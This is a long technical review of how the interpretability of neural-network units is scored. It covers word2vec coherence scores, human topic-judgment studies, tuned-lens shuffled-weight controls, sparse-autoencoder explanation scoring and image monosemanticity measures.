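The highest score is four times the lowest, although the topics are identical. For each source, longer vectors gave lower scores. With three of the four GloVe sets, Fang found no significant differences among three kinds of topic model on the journalists' tweets, but with the vectors trained for the study, two of the models were significantly better than the third.

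Fang's own vectors also agreed better with people's preferences than the GloVe vectors did. The GloVe vectors trained on tweets did no better than those trained on Wikipedia, so training on tweets may not explain the advantage. Fang's vectors also differed from the GloVe sets in the training method and in reducing words to their stems, and either could have helped.

Fang suggests that the 2015 tweets covered more of the relevant background, partly because they came from the same period as the tweets under study. That is plausible for hashtags, which come and go within weeks. But the background tweets stopped on 30 June, so they cover only part of the period of the journalists' tweets, which ran until 19 August.

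### Why AG's News and DBPedia score so low

Nobody has tested why these two datasets score so much lower than Yelp and Yahoo! Answers, so what follows is inference from the published figures.

Yelp reviews and Yahoo! Answers score about three times as high as AG's News. A poor match between the documents and the Google News vectors doesn't explain this difference, because AG's News consists of news stories and should suit those vectors best, while the other two datasets are informal writing by the public.

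The size of the networks doesn't explain the gap either. Among the dense networks, the one for AG's News apparently had the largest top layer and the one for DBPedia the smallest, yet both scored low. The TSE-Nets had between 1.69 and 1.81 million parameters on all four datasets, yet their scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.17. The number of categories doesn't explain it either, since AG's News has 4 and DBPedia has 14, while Yelp has 5 and Yahoo! Answers has 10.

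Names may be a better explanation. News stories and encyclopedia entries are full of the names of people, companies and places, and many of these names in lower case either lack a vector or have a misleading one. Reviews and everyday questions contain fewer names. This explanation fits all four datasets, but the *New York Times* is also full of names, and HLTA's topics scored higher there than on any other collection. Names also can't explain an AG's News list such as "noted furious harsh concessions".

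Task difficulty may also explain the differences in scores. The dense networks correctly classified 98% of DBPedia entries and 92% of AG's News stories, but only 72% of Yahoo! questions and 59% of Yelp reviews. If a few words are enough to identify the category, a network can do well even when many of its top-layer units respond to nothing in particular, and those units' low scores would pull down the average. Short documents could lower it further. AG's News contains only headlines and brief descriptions, and DBPedia only titles and abstracts, so most words appear in very few documents and correlate only weakly with any unit.

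Task difficulty fits the figures better than names do, but four datasets are far too few to settle which explanation is right. We could probably tell them apart if we knew each top word's correlation with its unit and whether the word has a word2vec vector.

### Making scores easier to compare

The easiest improvement is to report coverage. For each dataset, researchers could give the share of the vocabulary that has a vector, the share of top words that has one, and the average number of word pairs used to compute a unit's score. The share of top words matters most, because the words that describe the units could often lack vectors even when most of the vocabulary has them. Coverage figures would reveal another case like Sogou, but not problems with words like "cnn" and "turkey", whose vectors have the wrong meaning.

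Training vectors on the documents themselves would fix both problems, since nearly every word would have a vector based on how those documents use it. But the vectors would be less accurate. Google advises that the quality of word vectors rises significantly with the amount of training text, and AG's News probably has only a few million words, against 100 billion for the Google News vectors. The score would also no longer be an outside check. Words that occur together in the documents would get similar vectors, which would further favour networks that group such words by design. Comparing datasets would be harder too, because each would have its own vectors with its own typical cosines. Training on a large outside text from the same field, such as Fang's random tweets, avoids some of these problems, but someone has to find or collect the text.

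Another option is to use subword vectors. FastText, a later relative of word2vec, builds a word's vector from short strings of letters inside it, so it can produce vectors for words missing from its training text. The misspelling "spicey" would probably end up near "spicy" because they share most of these strings. But different forms of one word also share letters, so a list such as "models model modeling" might score even higher than it does now. If the training text contained no pinyin, FastText would still produce vectors for Sogou's pinyin, with no sign that they were meaningless. Couto et al. (2026) compare word2vec, FastText, GloVe and BERT, a language model, as ways to measure topic coherence, and note that researchers still don't fully understand how well they work.

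Comparisons between datasets would benefit most from a separate baseline for each vocabulary. The average cosine of about 0.06 between random words came from a general sample and may be wrong for a vocabulary of restaurant words or company names. The baseline should be the average cosine over all pairs of words in the dataset's own vocabulary. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has almost 50 million pairs, but the formula based on the length of the vectors' sum, where m is the number of vocabulary words that have a vector, avoids computing them one by one.

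If the baseline were 0.09 for Yahoo! Answers and 0.03 for AG's News, the TSE-Net would score 0.08 above chance on the first and 0.02 above chance on the second, a smaller gap than the raw scores suggest. Even these differences wouldn't be fully comparable, because vocabularies differ in how many closely related words they contain. A researcher could estimate the achievable score for a dataset by taking random words from its vocabulary, finding the nine nearest neighbours of each within that vocabulary, and scoring the resulting lists. If these lists averaged 0.50 for one dataset and 0.30 for another, a unit score of 0.25 would be much more impressive on the second.

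## Whether people agree with the score

The papers that compared neural networks had no human judges, so most of the evidence that people would agree with the word2vec score comes from topic models, where researchers have compared similar scores with human judgments since 2010. The closest test applied the same formula, with the same Google News vectors, to 300 lists of topic words. The scores agreed moderately well with people's ratings, but several equally simple measures agreed better.

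### Rating lists and spotting intruders

Researchers usually test whether a word list makes sense in one of two ways. In a rating test, people grade the list, normally on a three-point scale. In a word intrusion test, which Jonathan Chang and others introduced in 2009, people see some of a topic's top words mixed with one word that doesn't belong, and try to pick it out. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "painting paintings casualties painter literary poems", where the odd word is "casualties".

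The intruder has a low probability in the topic under test but a high probability in another, so people can't find it just by looking for a rare word. Someone guessing among six words would find it one time in six. In Chang's experiment, people found it about 80% of the time for LDA topics.

People can rate a list as useful without being able to say what it is about, but to find the intruder in an intrusion test, they need some idea of what the other words share. Intrusion tests work less well for lists that are only partly coherent. Lim and Lauw (2023) point out in *Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models* that a list that already has one stray word gives people two candidates for the intruder. Their accuracy then drops to about 50%, although nearly all the words still fit together. On a three-point rating scale, by contrast, a perfect list and a list with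 one stray word may both get full marks.

### Agreement with ratings of topics

Couto, Parapar and Losada (2026), in *A study of word embedding models for measuring topic coherence*, tested the formula with the Google News vectors. They reused ratings that Aletras and Stevenson had collected in 2013 for LDA topics from three collections: 47,229 *New York Times* articles, 20,000 newsgroup messages and 30,000 scientific articles on genomics. Each collection supplied 100 ten-word lists. Groups of 24 to 26 people rated the lists as useless, average or useful. Aletras and Stevenson discarded the ratings of anyone who misjudged control lists with obvious answers.

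Couto and colleagues scored each list with vectors from seven sources. They also tried older measures that count how often words occur together. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the human ratings.

| Measure | Newsgroups | *New York Times* | Genomics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors | 0.825 | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.775 |
| NPMI, counted in Wikipedia | 0.766 | 0.777 | 0.663 | 0.735 |
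| PMI, counted in Wikipedia | 0.731 | 0.753 | 0.653 | 0.712 |
| FastText vectors | 0.701 | 0.612 | 0.670 | 0.661 |
| NPMI, counted in the topics' own documents | 0.473 | 0.786 | 0.485 | 0.581 |
| word2vec, Google News vectors | 0.523 | 0.589 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Conditional probability, counted in Wikipedia | 0.662 | 0.496 | 0.510 | 0.556 |
| MPNet vectors | 0.369 | 0.721 | 0.274 | 0.455 |
| ALBERT vectors | 0.414 | 0.623 | 0.322 | 0.453 |
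| RoBERTa vectors | 0.040 | 0.432 | 0.099 | 0.190 |
| BERT vectors | −0.365 | −0.041 | 0.014 | −0.131 |

The bottom four rows use vectors from language models, which normally adjust a word's vector to fit the words around it. A list of top words has no sentences, so Couto and colleagues used the models' vectors from before any adjustment. BERT's vectors improved considerably after the first layer of processing, but even its best layer did worse than GloVe.

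If the scores and ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.58 means that the word2vec score puts two randomly chosen lists in the same order as people do about 70% of the time. The figure is about 79% with GloVe vectors, and chance would give 50%.

Hoyle and colleagues report that in Aletras and Stevenson's data, a single rater's marks for the *New York Times* topics correlated on average at about 0.70 with the mean marks of the other raters. The word2vec score, at 0.59, was therefore somewhat worse than a single rater at matching the average opinion, while the GloVe score, at 0.76, was slightly better.

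Couto and colleagues attribute GloVe's lead to its method, which uses counts from the whole training text, while word2vec learns from one small window at a time. But the training texts also differed. The GloVe and FastText vectors were trained partly on Wikipedia, and Google's word2vec vectors only on news. The comparison doesn't include word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, which would show whether the method or the text is responsible. Lower-case names in the topics, such as "clinton" and "nasa", may also have lowered word2vec's results. Both problems would affect hidden units in much the same way, so the best available estimate of how well the neuron score agrees with people is word2vec's 0.58 rather than GloVe's 0.78.

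Another method, TBuckets, is designed to distinguish two clear themes from one vague one, which the average cannot do. It finds the main directions among a list's GloVe vectors and puts each word in a bucket for the direction it fits best. A list with one dominant bucket gets a high score, and a list that splits into several similar buckets gets a low one. Couto and colleagues quote an average correlation of 0.806 from the TBuckets paper, which apparently used a different kind of correlation. If the figures are roughly comparable, considering the arrangement of the words adds only about 0.03 to the correlation achieved by GloVe's plain average. For LDA topics, then, ignoring arrangement may matter less than the algebra suggests.

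### Choosing between two topics

Fang asked online workers which of two similar topics was more coherent. The topics came from the New York journalists' tweets and from tweets about a televised debate before the 2015 British election, with 300 pairs from each. At least five workers judged each pair, and if neither topic had won after five votes, Fang collected more until one did.

With vectors that Fang trained on tweets, people preferred the higher-scoring topic in 64% to 71% of the journalists' pairs, depending on the training settings, and in 60% or 61% of the debate pairs. With ready-made GloVe vectors, the figures were 45% to 51% for the journalists' pairs and 39% to 46% for the debate pairs. Choosing at random would match people's preferences about half the time, because every pair ended up with a preferred topic and two average cosines almost never tie. Fang instead uses a chance level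 of 33%, because workers could also answer that they had no preference. Compared with 50%, the ready-made vectors were no help on these tweets, and Fang's own vectors were modestly useful.

GloVe was the best source of vectors in one study and useless in the other, so a method that works well on one kind of text may not work on another. Averaging cosines wasn't consistently better than counting words either. PMI counted in tweets matched people's choices for 76% of the journalists' pairs, the best result of any measure, but for only 51% of the debate pairs.

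The instructions may have favoured this kind of score. Fang told the workers to consider, among other things, how many of the ten words were semantically similar, which is close to what an average cosine measures. People trying to name each topic might have chosen differently.

Researchers have used the neuron score mainly to compare whole networks, and Fang also compared whole topic models. On the journalists' tweets, people preferred standard LDA to a version designed for Twitter, with average vote shares of 0.64 and 0.55. Scores from the vectors that Fang judged best were higher for the Twitter version, averaging 0.080 against 0.065 for LDA, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the debate tweets, scores from the same vectors ranked the models in the same order as people did.

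A 2016 paper by Nikolenko also averaged word2vec similarities for topics. According to Couto and colleagues, Nikolenko measured the average distance between the vectors of a topic's top words, using cosine and two other kinds of distance. The experiments used Russian web text, so they provide little evidence about the Google News vectors.

### When automatic scores and people disagree

The best-known criticisms of automatic coherence concern measures that count how often words co-occur. They also matter for an average of word2vec similarities, because word2vec vectors reflect co-occurrence too.

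Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two newer neural topic models on articles from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. At least 15 people judged each topic in each test. D-VAE, one of the neural models, had clearly the best NPMI scores, and LDA was clearly second. The models' scores from people were much closer together. D-VAE did better than LDA in the intrusion test but worse in the ratings.

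They then estimated how often such a disagreement occurs. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and tested both the automatic and the human scores for a significant difference between the sets. When NPMI showed a difference, the human scores showed none in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the test and on where the counts came from. The lowest rate for any measure was 19%. Someone who picks the model with the significantly higher automatic score will therefore often be picking between models that people find equally coherent.

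The correlations for individual topics, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.48 with counts from a large body of text, were also lower than in the study by Couto and colleagues. One likely reason is that Hoyle and colleagues picked the version of each model with the highest NPMI, which would have left few very bad topics. Telling a good list from nonsense is easier than ranking two decent lists, and comparing well-trained networks may mostly involve ranking decent lists.

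Obscure words explain part of the disagreement. People said they knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA, but only 70% for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic, "inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr 9mo nyse outst dec", consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports. Its NPMI was very high, at 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3 on average. Even so, 77% of them found the intruder, so they could evidently see that the words belonged together.

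The human tests can also be wrong. "Bedroom room bath taxes year market listed kitchen broker weeks" comes from property listings in the *New York Times*, but only 23% of people found the intruder. A hidden unit that detected property listings might have similar top words and so fail an intrusion test, even though anyone who read the documents would understand the unit immediately.

Hoyle and colleagues are also wary of topic models that use word vectors in training, since these models could produce word lists with high coherence scores without describing the documents any better. The tree-based sparse networks have a similar built-in advantage, so a correlation measured on ordinary LDA topics may not hold for their lists.

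In *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, Doogan and Buntine (2021) asked people to name topics, a more practical test than rating them. Four experts tried to label each of 390 ten-word lists from tweets about Australian politics. None of the coherence measures, which all use co-occurrence counts, correlated significantly with how many experts could label a list or how far their labels agreed. Each test covered up to 130 lists, and the larger tests would very likely have detected a correlation as high as 0.58.

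One list that the experts couldn't label, "red wear flag blue gold black tape tie green iron", had the ninth highest NPMI of 60. Its word2vec score would probably be misleadingly high too, because names of colours tend to have similar vectors.

Doogan and Buntine also had two experts read the 30 most representative tweets for each of 120 topics. One topic's word list, which begins "law bill power gun democracy control", was labelled "Gun control", but its tweets were labelled "Foreign Interference Act". The word list was easy to interpret but misleading about the topic. A hidden unit could have the same problem, and neither the word2vec score nor any test that shows people only the words would reveal it.

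### How much people agree with one another

Lim and Lauw reached a more favourable conclusion about co-occurrence measures. They built 800 ten-word lists from word statistics instead of a topic model, so that the lists ranged from closely related words to random ones. They divided 40 people into eight groups of five and gave each group 100 lists. Each person sorted the words in each list into sets that belonged together and marked any that fitted nowhere. This task would suit hidden units well because it can distinguish a list with two clear themes from one with a single theme and some strays.

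For each list, the researchers calculated the average share of word pairs that people put in the same set. This average had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.66 with most of the measures when the counts came from Wikipedia, and a weaker correlation when they came from specialised scientific texts. None of the measures used learned word vectors, so this result supports the word2vec score only indirectly.

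People's answers varied a lot. Lim and Lauw measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone gives identical answers. It averaged 0.37, compared with 0.12 for random answers. Disagreement among people therefore accounts for part of any gap between an automatic score and a human judgment, and averaging over more people reduces that part.

In one of the eight groups, the answers had little or no correlation with the automatic measures. Lim and Lauw (2024), in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations*, suggest that weaker English was the reason. Nobody in that group rated their own English above 80 out of 100, while the average across all groups was 84. They report that self-rated English explains about 98% of the variation between groups, but they forced the fitted line through zero, which gives a high figure for almost any two positive quantities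 that don't vary much. The ordinary correlation between the groups' average English ratings and their internal agreement, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.42, which could easily be chance with eight groups.

Five people can give an unrepresentative answer. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 15 people per topic to reliably detect differences between models.

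### An intrusion test on a language model

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the closest test on the units of a neural network, in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They studied sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite another model's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope these features will be easier to interpret. Paulo and Belrose took their features from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters.

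Many of the features responded to more than one word in a passage, so Paulo and Belrose used short passages instead of single words. For each test, a judge saw four passages in which a feature was active and one in which it wasn't, and tried to find the odd one out. The four passages had highlighting where the feature was active, and the fifth had random words highlighted.

The researchers acted as the human judges, so the results may not represent people who know less about such features. They tested 56 features, mostly 10 to 20 times each, and found the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They did better on passages where the feature was strongly active, averaging 78% at the highest levels. A unit can therefore be easier to interpret when it is most active than at other levels, but its top-word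 list summarises the whole range in a single list.

Paulo and Belrose then tried replacing the human judges with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the same test, its accuracy across the features correlated with the humans' accuracy at 0.84. The two human judges correlated with each other at 0.87, on a smaller set of features with only a few tests each, so the model agreed with a person almost as well as another person did.

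Their substitute, which needed less computation, used a small embedding model with 22 million parameters to turn each passage into one vector. For a new passage in which the feature was active, they compared its average cosine similarity with other active passages to its average with inactive ones. They did the reverse for a new inactive passage. If the feature responds to something recognisable, each new passage should be closer to its own kind. These scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human results. With 56 features, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.25 to 0.66 for the vectors and 0.74 to 0.90 for the language model, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

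Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model was too small and that its vectors reflected the whole passage rather than the highlighted words. For example, a feature that responds to the word "because" might be active in passages about cooking, tax law and football. A person would notice the highlighted word at once, but the vectors for the three passages would have little in common.

The word2vec score compares single words, so the surrounding text can't skew it, but that text also can't help show what a word means or why a unit responded to it. The 0.48 result therefore doesn't estimate how well the word2vec score would do on the same features. Unlike the word2vec score, the passage method also has the advantage of a baseline, because the inactive passages show how similar unrelated text would be.

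*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* and a 2018 paper by Subramanian and others also used word intrusion on the individual dimensions of word vectors. They show that the task works on lists that don't come from a topic model, but they don't show that an average cosine can replace human judges.

### From topic lists to hidden units

The neuron score first reduces a hidden unit to a word list, then turns that list into a number. The result from Couto and colleagues gives some reason to trust the second step but doesn't support the first.

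Even if the correlation of 0.58 holds for hidden units, most of the published gaps between networks are too small to matter much to a reader. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, as guessed earlier, the sparse Boltzmann machine's lead of 0.0226 on CiteULike is 0.28 standard deviations. Multiplying by 0.58 gives an expected difference in human ratings of about 0.16 standard deviations, which few people would notice when reading the lists. The TSE-Net's lead of 0.0515 on Yelp implies a modest difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, which people might notice.

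Averaging over hundreds of units cancels errors that are as likely to raise a unit's score as to lower it, but not errors that favour one kind of network. For example, if a sparse network's lists contain more forms of the same word, its average will be too high however many units it has.

A direct test could use Paulo and Belrose's passage method. People would see four documents on which a hidden unit is highly active and one on which it isn't, and try to find the odd one out. The results wouldn't depend on the top-word list or the Google News vectors, so comparing them with the unit scores would test both parts of the method together.

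## Tests against random controls, and later measures

Researchers can check a score without human judges by applying it to something random. If scrambled weights score nearly as well as trained ones, a high score is weak evidence that the network learned anything meaningful. None of the papers that compared networks with the word2vec score ran this check. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) ran it for almost the same formula on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

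### Turning weights into a list of tokens

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to score how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

Many of the model's weights form vectors of the same length as the hidden state, because they read from it or add to it. A researcher can also multiply such a vector by the unembedding matrix and list the k tokens with the highest scores. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the unembedding matrix contains (0.9, 0.2) for "Paris", (0.8, 0.3) for "Rome" and (−0.2, 0.7) for "because". A neuron that adds (1, 0.5) to the hidden state raises the scores of these tokens by 1.00, 0.95 and 0.15, so its top two tokens are "Paris" and "Rome".

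Making this list requires no documents. For a neuron's output weights, it shows which tokens the neuron makes the model more likely to produce, whereas a list of correlated words shows what the neuron responds to. The two can differ. For example, a neuron might respond to the phrase "the capital of" and promote the names of cities. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore has an AI agent explain both what a unit responds to and what it promotes, and scores the two explanations separately.

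This way of reading weights, called the logit lens, often fails in the early layers, where the hidden state can encode information differently from the last layer. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens first passes the vector through a transformation, learned separately for each layer, that brings the early hidden states as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They wanted to know whether this produces more meaningful lists, but judging the lists by hand would have been slow and subjective.

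### The formula

Belrose and colleagues scored each list by the average cosine similarity of its tokens, using BPEmb, a published collection of vectors for pieces of words. Subword vectors suit the task because a language model's tokens are often fragments such as "ing", which the Google News vectors aren't designed to cover. The researchers give a different reason, that BPEmb is already trained and so lets others reproduce the scores exactly, but the same is true of the Google News vectors. They also tried FastText and report that BPEmb matched human judgment better, though they give no figures.

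Their average includes the similarity of each token with itself:

$$I = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos(t_i, t_j) = \frac{1}{k} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)C$$

Here $C$ is the usual average over pairs of different tokens. The sum has k² terms, and k of them compare a token with itself and equal 1, which produces the 1/k.

The paper doesn't give k, the number of tokens in each list, for its main results, so nobody can convert the scores exactly into the usual average. Unrelated tokens with an average cosine of zero would score 1/k, and the lowest score is 0.0688, so k was probably at least 15. Another experiment in the same appendix used 30. If k was 30 here too, scores of 0.0695 and 0.1164 correspond to usual averages of 0.037 and 0.086. Subtracting one score from another largely avoids the problem because the 1/k cancels.

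### Shuffled weights as a control

As a control, Belrose and colleagues randomly shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which kept the same numbers but removed any pattern that training had given the matrix. They then made and scored lists from both the real and the shuffled matrices.

The results cover four kinds of matrix in Pythia 125M, a small open language model. Two belong to attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head's query-key matrix determines which positions it draws from, and its output-value matrix determines what it outputs. The other two hold the input and output weights of the model's ordinary neurons. The researchers also split the matrices into pairs of singular vectors, where an input along one vector produces an output along the other.

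| Source of the lists | Logit lens, real | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real | Tuned lens, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-value, left singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0698 | 0.1240 | 0.1164 |
| Output-value, right singular vectors | 0.1164 | 0.0695 | 0.1667 | 0.1157 |
| Query-key, left singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0697 | 0.1240 | 0.1177 |
| Query-key, right singular vectors | 0.1164 | 0.0688 | 0.1667 | 0.1165 |
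| Input weights, singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0689 | 0.1193 | 0.1163 |
| Input weights of single neurons | 0.0864 | 0.0689 | 0.1564 | 0.1262 |
| Output weights, singular vectors | 0.0728 | 0.0691 | 0.1196 | 0.1163 |
| Output weights of single neurons | 0.0796 | 0.0688 | 0.1630 | 0.1532 |

Most of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens also appears in shuffled matrices, which contain no learned pattern. On the right singular vectors of the output-value matrices, the tuned lens raises the score from 0.1164 to 0.1667. It raises the score of the shuffled matrices from 0.0695 to 0.1157, a gain about 92% as large. A shuffled matrix read through the tuned lens scores almost the same as a real one read through the logit lens.

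The paper warns about this but doesn't explain why it happens. The cause may be that the learned transformation pushes every vector, including random ones, toward a limited group of tokens with similar BPEmb vectors.

The margin between the scores for real and shuffled weights is the useful measure, and it is positive in every row of the table. The paper's text describes this margin as consistently larger with the tuned lens, but in the table it is larger in only five of the eight rows. Two of those five are the query-key rows, whose real scores match the output-value scores to four decimal places. Different matrices are very unlikely to produce scores that close, so these figures may be a copying error. The paper also mentions early experiments on larger models, in which both lenses performed poorly.

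The last row is the most relevant to neurons because it scores the tokens that individual neurons promote. These neurons beat their control by only about 0.01 with either lens. The best singular vectors beat their control by about five times as much, although their score of 0.1667 was only slightly higher than the neurons' tuned-lens score of 0.1630. Comparing the scores without the controls would therefore make the neurons seem nearly as interpretable as the singular vectors.

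A few vectors can produce a clear difference in mean score between real and shuffled matrices. Belrose and colleagues plotted the scores of the right singular vectors of the output-value matrices and found that most scored no higher than vectors from shuffled matrices, while a minority scored much higher. For example, if 90% of the vectors averaged 0.0695, like the shuffled ones, the other 10% would have to average 0.54 to bring the overall mean to 0.1164. The share of vectors that outscore, say, 99% of the shuffled ones would be more informative than the mean.

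The researchers say that their score rarely rated a meaningless list highly, but sometimes missed lists that people could interpret. Some of these lists contained tokens related by grammar. Others made sense as a whole, but their individual pairs of words didn't. For example, "red octagon halt intersection" would make many readers think of a stop sign, although "octagon" on its own has little to do with "halt" or "intersection".

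### Controls for the word2vec score

Similar controls would be easy to run for the networks in the earlier comparisons. The simplest is to pool the top words of all a network's units and randomly regroup them into lists of ten. The new lists contain the same words, with the same frequencies and the same missing vectors, so any difference in score must come from how the units group the words. This would be a better baseline than the average cosine of random word pairs.

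A harder test is to give the network random weights and build new lists from its activations. Such a network could well score higher than random word lists. Suppose "goal" happens to get a large positive weight in one unit. The unit will then tend to be active on football stories, so "match" and "league" will correlate with it too, even without training. Part of a trained network's score may likewise come from words occurring together in the documents, and an untrained copy would show how much.

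### From word lists to written explanations

Most researchers who study the units of language models no longer describe them with lists of words. Unlike a unit in a bag-of-words network, a unit in a transformer can activate on a word in one context but not in another.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes neurons of both kinds in a small model trained on children's stories. One neuron responds to the verbs "plan", "brainstorm" and "discuss", which would make a good word list. Another activates on the moral lesson at the end of a story. "The moral of the story" describes this neuron well, but its top words could be almost anything.

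In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method that can handle such a neuron. A language model reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes an explanation. A language model then uses only the explanation to predict the activations on each token of some text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations (summarised in Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). This is now called simulation scoring.

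In two versions that take less compute, the judge, normally also a language model, gives only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge reads a passage and decides whether it would activate the unit. In fuzzing, the judge reads a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens fit the explanation.

The *Sparse Transformer* paper also compared sparse and dense networks, using a form of detection. Unlike in the earlier comparisons, the sparsity is in the activations: only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active on any token. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for each of 100 neurons and then used it to classify 20 new passages per neuron, half of which activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width and 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%. The confidence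 intervals for the sparse and dense models are far from overlapping, a much clearer result than any of the word2vec comparisons produced.

### Random transformers score well too

Heap and colleagues tested whether explanation scores can be used to distinguish a trained transformer from a random one. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, along with three random versions of them. The first had all its weights replaced with random values, the second kept only its trained token embeddings, and the third was the model before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and scored 100 features from each autoencoder by fuzzing.

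In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower. Another control replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and its scores were close to chance. So the scoring method can give meaningless features near-chance scores, but it doesn't do so for the features of a random transformer.

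That control also suggests why. In a random transformer, a word such as "because" gets the same starting vector every time, and the random layers preserve some of that information. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active only on "because", and a language model can easily explain that feature and accurately predict when it is active. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens, and found that features in random models tended to concentrate on one or a few. In the trained model, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the scores didn't reflect this.

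Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. Explanation scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. This doesn't show that random features score well, because the rest of the autoencoder still learned from the data. The interpretability comparison also relied on a single training run.

These experiments show that a high explanation score doesn't prove that a unit was learned. The scores can still be informative. A feature that detects "because" is easy to understand whether or not training created it, and the *Sparse Transformer* results show that the scores can separate clear neurons from unclear ones. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones.

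### How much the procedure affects the score

Explanation scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the unit. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of them: the body of text, the random sample of passages, the language model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. They studied features from two language models and measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. This share is 1 if every repetition gives each feature the same score, and near 0 if the scores from one run don't help predict those from the next.

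| What changed, in Pythia-160M | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Body of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Drawing a new sample of passages from the same text almost completely changed the ranking of features under simulation scoring. The ten best features on two general collections of web text overlapped less than expected by chance. Some features may be specific to one kind of text, such as computer code, but that can hardly explain a difference between two collections of ordinary web pages.

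Averages over many features were steadier, with mean detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different bodies of text. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing whole networks than for choosing individual features to study, but still not reliable enough to settle most comparisons. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. The three designs may have been about equally interpretable, in which case there was no large difference to find. The study also used one judge, one layer of each model and at most 267 features per condition.

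Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic flaw in the fuzzing data on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their explanations. The software that built the tests highlighted an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activated a GPT-2 feature and 3.6 in those that didn't. A rule that only counted highlights, given the number to expect in the inactive passages, was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the explanations. A similar rule that wasn't given this number was still 90.2% accurate on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

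This doesn't prove that the language models used the clue. When Chen removed it, the score of the one judge tested didn't change, and there was no evidence that published rankings were wrong. A separate test on ordinary stretches of text was also reassuring. The judge's predictions of a feature's activations had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real values when it was given the right explanation, and 0.01 when it was given another feature's. Chen recommends publishing, next to the real score, the best score that a rule can get without using the explanation.

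### Average similarity for images

Researchers still average pairwise similarity when studying models that process images, but they compare the inputs directly instead of using a word list. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), argue that images suit this approach because a single image can activate a neuron without context, while a word often needs a sentence to make its meaning clear.

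Their Monosemanticity Score uses a separate network, called an image encoder, to turn each image into a vector. It then averages the cosine similarities of all pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the neuron strongly:

$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images n and m, and $a_n$ is the neuron's activation on image n, rescaled to range from 0 to 1. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1 and 0.9 on two pictures of parrots and 0.1 on a picture of a ruler. If the parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the ruler picture, the plain average is 0.33. The weighted average is 0.68, because the pairs that include the ruler get little weight.

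The weights remove the need for a cut-off, so the score no longer misses a second meaning that appears just below tenth place. They also make the score depend on how active a neuron usually is. For example, suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on the 1% of images that show parrots, and 0.5 on everything else. Pairs of parrot images get only 0.01²/0.505², or 0.04%, of the total weight, so the neuron scores about the same as an average pair of images, even though its top images all show parrots. If its activation on the other images were 0, only pairs of parrot images would affect the score.

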